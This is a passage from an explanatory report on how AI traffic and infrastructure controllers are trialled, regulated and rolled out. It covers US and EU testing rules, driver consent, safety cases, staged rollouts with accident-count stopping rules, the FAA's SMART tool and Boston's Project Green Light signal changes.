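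### Permission to experiment on American roads

Regulators affect the evidence earlier than privacy rules do, because they decide which trials can happen. In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration publishes the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, the national standard for signs, signals and road markings. An agency that wants to try something the manual doesn't allow must request permission to experiment. The request must describe the problem, the device, the locations and the duration, and include an evaluation plan. The agency must also promise to report progress twice a year, restore the site within three months of the experiment's end, and stop if it finds the experiment is causing significant safety problems.

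Many of the trials in earlier sections would have benefited from these conditions, but the conditions apply to the device that drivers see, not the software behind it. Agencies generally need no experimental approval to replace a timetable or a set of rules with an AI if it controls an ordinary traffic signal or a standard variable speed limit sign. They therefore don't owe an evaluation plan or final report under this procedure. They may need approval for a new kind of sign that explains why the limit has dropped, even if the software stays the same. This gives agencies a reason to test new AI with standard signs, and the signs may partly explain a disappointing result.

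The duty to stop also needs careful wording. At a site with one accident a year, about one in 18 of the 42-day trials would have an accident on an AI day even if the AI were exactly as safe as the operators. An agency that stopped after any such accident would lose those trials needlessly. A better rule would be to pause the trial, find out whether the AI's commands contributed, and then decide whether to continue.

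### The EU's rules for tests in real conditions

The EU's AI Act regulates the software itself, and its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Its original list of these, in Annex III, includes safety components for managing road traffic and for supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. An AI that sets motorway speed limits could qualify, while one that cools an ordinary office usually wouldn't.

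artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* sets out how a developer can test a high-risk system in real conditions before selling it or putting it into service. The developer has to submit a testing plan to the national authority and obtain approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The developer also has to register the test. A test may last no longer than it needs to, and at most six months, with one possible extension of six months if the developer notifies the authority in advance.

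The 42-day trial fits easily within this limit, but a test of accident rates doesn't. If an AI runs one site every day for the full 12 months without an accident, the 95% upper bound on its accident rate is about three a year, or about six a year if it alternates with human operators. To get that bound below one a year in the same 12 months, the developer would need at least three accident-free sites under the AI every day, or six with alternating control. Most evidence about rare accidents would therefore have to come after the system goes into service.

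Registration could help reveal unpublished trials, but it does little for the public because, by default, only the authorities and the European Commission can see the entries for tests under Article 60. Tests of traffic and utility systems go into national registers instead of the EU database. If a vendor ran ten trials and published one, an authority could check the register for the other nine, but a researcher who read the published trial could not.

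The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on July 8, amended the Act. It came into force on July 27, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes. The regulation delayed the main duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027, for the uses in Annex III, and by 12 months, to August 2028, for AI in regulated products. Article 60 is in a separate chapter of the Act, with a general start date of August 2, 2026, so for now a developer may find it easier to put a system straight into service than to test it formally.

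The amendment also extended Article 60 to some regulated products and created a separate route for others. *Article 60a* lets each EU country decide whether to allow tests of AI in products on another list, which includes cars and aircraft. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that machinery has moved to this list too. A country that allows such tests must adopt its own framework, with a testing plan that the developer and the authority agree on, and must help developers get access to public infrastructure. This could make trials on real roads easier to arrange. But developers will go where the rules are most permissive, and a car that does well on one country's roads may do worse elsewhere.

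The Act also requires that subjects freely consent before the test, after learning its aims and any inconvenience it may cause them, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*. The Act defines a subject as a person who "participates" in the test. A volunteer in a car with experimental software clearly participates, but it is much less clear whether a driver who passes under an AI-set speed limit does. If such drivers are subjects, a highway trial would need consent from everyone on the road, which is impossible. Otherwise, the people most exposed to the trial have no say under this article.

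### What fixed limits prevent a trial from finding out

Even an approved trial limits what the AI can do. Nashville's rules allow a drop of at most 10 mph between signs, so a change from 70 to 30 mph takes at least two miles. Data from this highway can't show whether a sharper drop would delay fewer drivers or cause more crashes, because no driver there has seen one.

The statistical methods for switchbacks can't show the effects of commands that a rule forbids. Analysts can weight rare commands as Bojinov and colleagues weight rare sequences of controllers. If the AI shows 40 mph in only 1% of similar situations, each such case gets a weight of 100. If a rule forbids 40 mph, the AI never shows it, so there are no cases to weight. Analysts can still extrapolate from 50 and 60 mph, but then the answer comes from their model of how drivers behave.

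The same problem affects dangerous conditions. Suppose control returns to the operators whenever visibility falls below 200 meters. This protects drivers, but after ten years there will still be no evidence on how the AI handles thick fog. The operators' results in fog don't help much, because they reflect the operators' choices, not the AI's. If the agency won't let the AI work in fog until it has evidence of how the AI performs there, the rule becomes permanent.

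To learn what happens beyond a limit, organizers can test in a simulator first, then relax one limit at a time on randomly chosen days. They can also learn from choices the rules already allow. If both 50 and 60 mph are acceptable in a situation, the software can sometimes pick between them at random and record the result. Such a test costs little and adds little risk, but engineers learn only about the range they already considered safe.

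Removing the AI's limits altogether would usually be irresponsible, so a trial measures the AI and its limits together. If an agency in another state copies the software but sets different limits, it has a new system, and the old result applies only in part.

### Highway 68 and the consent of drivers

In early May 2026, nine traffic signals on California's Highway 68, between Salinas and the Monterey Peninsula, switched to software that adjusts their timing to live traffic. SFGATE's *The heavily congested Calif. highway now controlled by AI* (2026) told visitors they "may be unwittingly participating in an AI experiment". The signals look the same as before, and drivers who need the road can't avoid them.

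Caltrans, California's transportation department, is running a five-year pilot of Miovision's AI traffic software on State Route 68, and the Transportation Agency for Monterey County (TAMC) is paying $1.2 million for it. According to TAMC's *State Route 68 Scenic Corridor*, more than 26,000 vehicles use the road each day. Caltrans had proposed replacing all nine signals with roundabouts, and TAMC wants to know whether the software works well enough to make that expense unnecessary. OKDIARIO's *California rolled out its first AI-driven highway traffic management system* (2026) puts the cost of major rebuilding at more than $200 million and reports that a network of cameras and sensors feeds the software.

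TAMC plans to hire an outside consultant to evaluate the pilot, which is a strength. Its early published result is much less useful. Travel times improved in the main direction of traffic at peak hours, but signals can achieve this by giving the main road more green time and making side-street drivers wait longer. A fair evaluation would count everyone's delay, along with crashes, since safety is one of the wider project's aims. Five years is long enough to alternate between the new software and the old timing for a few weeks in each season, although TAMC and Caltrans have not announced plans to do this.

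Whether drivers were "unwitting" depends on what one expects an agency to do. TAMC's board voted for the pilot in March 2025. Caltrans' *Highway 68 Corridor to Move to Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) announced the pilot's location, date and length, and promised regular updates to the board. But the announcement didn't mention consent, and a tourist from another state would probably never have seen it.

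There is a good case for treating such pilots as research on human beings, because the agency changes what happens to thousands of people partly to learn from the result, and they can't opt out. The burdens may also fall on people who gain nothing, such as residents of a side street. A review board would ask who bears those burdens, what would make the agency stop, and whether it will publish a bad result. The burden is easier to see in a pilot launched in June on Interstate 15 in Temecula, California, where drivers could wait four minutes at an on-ramp so that traffic on the freeway keeps moving (TechSpot, *California tests smart freeway that could make drivers wait four minutes*, 2026).

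One argument against requiring consent for a trial is that highway agencies routinely change signal timing without asking anyone. If a permanent change needs no consent, it seems odd to require it for a temporary one whose effects the agency intends to measure. Such a rule could even make roads less safe, because an agency could avoid review by introducing the AI everywhere at once and not studying it. Individual consent is also impractical at a junction, because a signal can't give one driver the old timing and the next driver the new one.

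The main federal rule on human-subjects research in the United States, the Common Rule, applies to research that participating federal agencies conduct or fund. It defines research as a systematic investigation meant to produce generalizable knowledge. A county that runs a pilot to decide about its own roundabouts could argue that the pilot doesn't qualify. If a university ran the same pilot with federal money to publish findings about AI signals, the rule would probably apply, although drivers would experience the same thing. Even then, a review board could waive consent if the risk was minimal, the study was impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver didn't harm the drivers' rights or welfare.

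The arguments against individual consent are stronger than the arguments against review. An outside reviewer can examine the plan without the agency having to ask 26,000 drivers a day for permission, and the level of scrutiny can depend on the risk. Retiming a signal within its usual range needs little more than public notice. An AI that can hold people at a ramp for four minutes, or try speed limits that nobody has used on that road, needs closer review. The agency can give notice without spoiling the experiment if it publishes the purpose, the dates and the name of someone to complain to, but keeps the daily schedule of controllers secret until the trial ends.

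## Deciding on wider use after a short trial

Suppose the AI cuts delay in the 42-day trial, nobody has an accident, and the company that runs the site has 49 others like it. Ruling out a 20% increase in accidents would take thousands of such trials, so the managers can fairly object that they could never introduce anything new if they had to prove it safe first.

A short trial can't prove that an AI controller is safe, but human operators also start work without such proof. A new operator passes an exam, works some supervised shifts and then works alone, long before building up enough of an accident record to show how safe they are. Waiting for proof can also lead to more accidents. If each site averages one accident a year and the AI would halve that, each year of delay at 50 sites would lead to 25 accidents that the AI would have prevented.

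But the same argument would justify installing an AI that doubles accidents, because a six-week trial is too short to distinguish it from one that doesn't. The managers have to act without knowing which one they have, but they can work out how much harm the next step would do if the AI is worse than it looks, and how soon they would notice.

### What goes into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British law has required one for offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. For an AI that sets speed limits, the stated use might be running a specific version on a specific stretch of highway when the temperature is above freezing and an operator is on duty.

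Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the AI's commands could hurt someone. The AI could show a 70 mph limit just before a queue, keep showing an old limit after the radar fails, or change limits so often that drivers keep braking. For each hazard, the engineers state what prevents it and how they know the safeguard works.

The safeguard is often a fixed limit that runs separately from the AI. Such limits are valuable because they are simple enough to test completely. The Nashville signs can show five speeds, so a rule that compares a sign with its two neighbors has only 125 possible inputs. Engineers can try them all, which they can't do with the learned policy. But the rule would still allow 60 mph when that is too fast for a queue the radar has missed.

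The safety of wider use depends heavily on whether the fixed limit is independent of the AI. Suppose the AI gives a dangerous command once every 100 days and the limit blocks 99% of them. One then gets through about every 27 years. But if one in ten of those commands comes from a faulty sensor that also feeds the limit, the limit blocks none of that tenth, and a dangerous command gets through about every two and a half years. The 42-day trial would probably not reveal the difference, because there is an 81% chance that the AI gives no dangerous command in its 21 days.

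Simulation covers conditions that did not occur in the trial, and the ability to revert limits the damage if the rest of the argument is wrong. The trial supports some parts of the argument much better than others.

| Part of the safety case | What the 42-day trial adds | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Hazards that nobody had listed, found in override logs and complaints | Hazards that need rare conditions |
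| Fixed limits | Whether they work on the real equipment | Whether they would block a dangerous command that never came up |
| Simulation | Whether its predictions match measurements on ordinary days | Whether they match in a storm |
| Reverting | About ten real handovers from the AI to the operators | Whether a handover works in an emergency |
| Accident rate | Almost nothing | Almost everything |

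A short trial can also refute a safety case more easily than it can confirm one. At Darmstadt, three days on the real heating network were enough to show that the simulator had badly underestimated the shortfall in supply temperature.

### A staged rollout

The company could go from one site to 10, then 20, then all 50, limiting where and when the AI acts at each stage. The AI might start in daylight and dry weather, with the operators taking over in rain. Relaxing one limit at a time is best because, if near misses then rise, the engineers know which change to check first. A stage that runs from April to July does not justify lifting a limit on ice.

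Before each stage, the managers write down what would make them stop. If the AI's commands helped to cause an accident, every site with the same fault should return to its operators, regardless of the statistics. A limit on the total number of accidents is a separate safeguard for cases in which no single investigation finds the AI at fault. Someone outside the project should have the authority to apply both rules, because a manager who has promised savings can find reasons to delay stopping.

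Starting with a few sites helps mainly because accident reports arrive late. Suppose the AI is ten times as dangerous as the operators, reports take 30 days to arrive, and the AI is in charge nine days in ten. During those 30 days, the AI would have about 7 accidents on average at 10 sites and about 37 at 50 sites.

The operators run the site on the remaining day in ten, chosen at random. With 20 sites over about seven months, that provides roughly 400 operator days, enough to detect a change in delay of about 0.15 standard deviations if days and sites are independent. Comparing these days with the AI's days would show whether its advantage shrinks as equipment wears or staff lose interest. Operator days also test the handover and keep the operators in practice, since after two years of uninterrupted AI control there may be nobody on the night shift who remembers how to run the plant.

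One day in ten provides far too few accidents for a comparison, but the sites still waiting for the AI provide more. If the company randomizes the order in which sites get the AI, the waiting sites are a fair comparison group, and it doesn't have to delay any installation it could already have made. Managers choosing the order themselves would probably start with the best-run sites, which would make the AI look safer than it is.

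Software updates complicate the decision. The company would never reach 50 sites if it went back to a single site after every update, but if it never went back, most of the accident record would soon describe software no longer in use. As a compromise, engineers can replay recorded days through the new version and review every case where its commands differ from the old version's. They can then install it at a few randomly chosen sites while the others keep the old version. How much of the old record still counts depends on how strongly they can argue that the new version is no worse, and the conservative Bayesian method makes this dependence explicit.

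### One stopping rule in numbers

The stage with 20 sites ends when the AI has run for 10 site-years, which takes just under seven months. Years of records show that the operators average one accident per site per year, so the expected number of accidents is 10 if the AI is exactly as safe as they are. The rule is to stop at the 16th accident.

Assuming that accidents are independent, the number in the stage follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of rare events. If the AI is as safe as the operators, the false-alarm rate is

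$$P(X\ge16\mid\text{mean }10)=1-\sum_{k=0}^{15}\frac{e^{-10}\,10^k}{k!}\approx 4.9\%$$

If the AI has twice the operators' accident rate, it will have 20 accidents on average during the trial. The trial will miss the doubling if there are 15 or fewer, which has a probability of about 16%. Stopping at the 13th accident would cut that to 4% but raise the false-alarm rate to 21%. The choice depends on how much harm each mistake would do. A false alarm would lose the company some months of savings, but if the trial misses a doubling, the company could install a dangerous system at 30 more sites.

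Managers can check this count every day without raising the false-alarm rate because, unlike a p-value, an accident count never reverses direction.

The same calculation for every stage shows how little the early ones can detect:

| Stage | Time under the AI | Expected accidents if as safe as operators | Stop at | False alarm | Chance of missing a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42-day trial | 21 days | 0.06 | 1 | 6% | 89% |
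| 10 sites | 2.5 site-years | 2.5 | 6 | 4% | 62% |
| 20 sites | 10 site-years | 10 | 16 | 5% | 16% |
| 50 sites | 50 site-years | 50 | 63 | 4% | Under 0.01% |

An AI exactly as safe as the operators has about a one in eight chance of being stopped by a false alarm at some point in the last three stages, so the managers should decide in advance how an AI can resume after an investigation clears it. The rule is also slow. If the AI has double the operators' accident rate, its 16th accident comes after about eight site-years on average, when the operators would have had eight. About eight extra accidents therefore happen before the company has its answer. If each could kill someone, a stopping rule based on accidents is unacceptable as the main safeguard, and the case has to rest on the fixed limits and on near misses.

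If the AI passes the 20-site stage with exactly 10 accidents, the 95% upper limit on its rate is 1.7 accidents a year, which rules out a doubling of the accident rate but not a 50% increase.

This assumes that the operators' rate is still one accident per site per year. If heavier traffic has raised accidents by 30% everywhere, a harmless AI has a 24% chance of reaching 16 accidents. The 30 waiting sites provide a check on this. They run for about 17 site-years during the stage, so 22 accidents there instead of the expected 17 would suggest that something other than the AI has changed.

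### SMART's expansion from Washington to the whole country

The FAA began rolling out its planning tool SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) in stages. Days before the launch, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised "a slow roll into the airspace" (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). The FAA started around Washington on September 21, 2026, then added the en route centers in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami. It extended SMART to all 22 centers on November 10, although the planned 90-day evaluation would have run until December 20.

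The lawmakers who asked for a pause in October had understood that the evaluation would come before national use. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), they asked what data the FAA would track, which metrics would count as success and who would judge them. They also asked whether the FAA had completed its own formal safety risk assessment, how SMART performs in severe weather or with degraded data, and how staff record the advice they reject. A safety case and a stopping rule would answer much the same questions.

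The FAA's announcement in November didn't address the questions about testing and training (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*). Two weeks later, 24 House Democrats wrote that they had "yet to receive any substantive information" showing that the FAA had properly validated the system (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*). They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace. The FAA declined to comment and said it would answer the lawmakers directly (The Jerusalem Post, *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*). The FAA may have tested the system thoroughly, but the public can't check those tests.

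The controllers' union says the FAA did not consult it on SMART's design, testing or implementation, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026). Airlines had warned that an abrupt transition could cause unnecessary cancellations, although the heads of Delta and American have backed the tool. Don Beyer of Virginia, an early skeptic in Congress, said a conversation with the FAA's administrator had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*).

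The FAA's strongest argument is that SMART has very little authority. Duffy has called it "dumb AI". Several people can stop a bad suggestion before it affects a flight, and controllers still keep the aircraft apart. An advisory tool therefore needs less evidence than one that commands aircraft.

The strength of that protection depends on details that remain unclear. Ryan and Pope write that local managers decide whether to follow a recommendation, while Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), writes that local air traffic controllers can decide. One question in the October letter was whether a controller can still override a recommendation after the facility's leadership has accepted it. The letter also mentioned automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, particularly when they are overworked. If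 people approve nearly everything, the approval steps provide much less protection than their number suggests.

The 180 rerouted flights saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each, according to the published figures. Fewer than four flights a day were rerouted, while the FAA handles more than 45,000 flights a day. BigGo Finance estimates that all the fuel saved was worth about $62,000.

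Even as a measure of performance, this average is hard to interpret. It covers flights that staff chose to reroute, presumably because the new route looked better, and some of those flights might have received the same route without SMART. The saving is also relative to the original route, which was never flown, and the reported figures don't include any delay to other aircraft in airspace that the rerouted flights made busier.

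The FAA could get a fairer estimate of the time saved by withholding some recommendations at random and comparing flights with and without them. If flight times differ from the schedule with a standard deviation of 15 minutes, the FAA could estimate the average saving to within about 4 minutes by withholding half of 180 recommendations. Comparing delays before and after November 10 is now much less useful, because a telecommunications failure stopped flights nationwide for nearly five hours three days after the expansion. The FAA has ruled out SMART as a contributor to the failure, but the resulting delays would still distort the comparison.

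The savings provide almost no evidence about safety. Even if all 180 flights landed safely, that would rule out only accident rates above about one in 60 flights, and airline accidents are far rarer than that. The more likely danger is to other flights. A reroute moves an aircraft into another controller's sector, and if SMART sends too many there at once, that controller has more to handle and may miss a conflict between two other aircraft. The FAA could check for this by publishing how often sectors exceed their planned capacity and how often aircraft come too close together, with and without SMART's advice.

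### Boston's reversed signal changes

Boston's figures, unlike the FAA's, include how often the advice failed. Since 2024, the city has used Google's Project Green Light, which uses anonymized phone data to work out how each traffic signal runs and suggests small changes, such as moving five seconds from one phase to another. Jascha Franklin-Hodge, the city's former Chief of Streets, reports in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light* that Boston has made changes at more than a quarter of its 900 intersections with signals. Delay at the modified intersections fell by 13% on average, and the city reversed the changes at about a third of locations because they did not help or made things worse.

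City engineers review each suggestion before it takes effect. They catch cases where the software gets wrong how a complicated junction works, and they can reject a change that would help cars but keep pedestrians waiting outside a train station. Within a few weeks of a change, Google's system reports its effect and recommends whether to keep it. Boston could do all this without connecting the software to its signals, so engineers can undo a change by restoring the old timing.

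This check shows that expert review wasn't enough to predict which changes would work, since engineers had approved all of them and about one in three still failed. A city that skipped the measurement would have kept the failed changes and probably counted them as improvements. Some of the reversals may have been mistakes, because a good change can look bad during a few weeks of unusual traffic.

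The 13% is harder to interpret because Franklin-Hodge doesn't say whether it includes the reversed changes. Suppose it doesn't, and that delay rose by 5% at the reversed third while the changes were in place. The average effect of following a suggestion was then

$$\frac{2\times13\%-1\times5\%}{3}=7\%$$

Once Boston had restored the old timing at those intersections, the average benefit across all the modified ones would be 8.7%. All three figures are correct, but 13% describes the changes the city kept, 8.7% describes what its drivers now get, and 7% is what another city could expect from the suggestions before checking them. If the 13% already includes the failures, the changes Boston kept did better than 13%.

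Keeping only the successful changes can also show an average improvement even if none of the changes has any effect. Suppose ordinary variation in traffic gives each before-and-after comparison a standard deviation of 10%. If the city keeps the two-thirds with the best results, those will show an average cut in delay of about 5.5% by chance. The standard deviation would have to be about 24% for chance alone to produce the 13% cut, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole result, but it could explain part of it. Repairs may explain some of the rest, since a few of the suggestions turned out to reflect broken vehicle detectors or wrongly configured signals.

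Boston could remove the effect of this selection by measuring the kept intersections again over weeks that weren't used to decide which to keep. It could also return a random sample of these intersections to the old timing for a week or two. Measuring whole corridors would help too, because Green Light doesn't analyze the full network, and shortening the queue at one signal can lengthen the queue at the next.

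None of these checks would cover crashes, which are too rare at a single intersection to show up within weeks. Boston instead relies on fixed limits. A 45-foot crosswalk gets at least 20 seconds of crossing time, even if the software could reduce delay by shortening that time.
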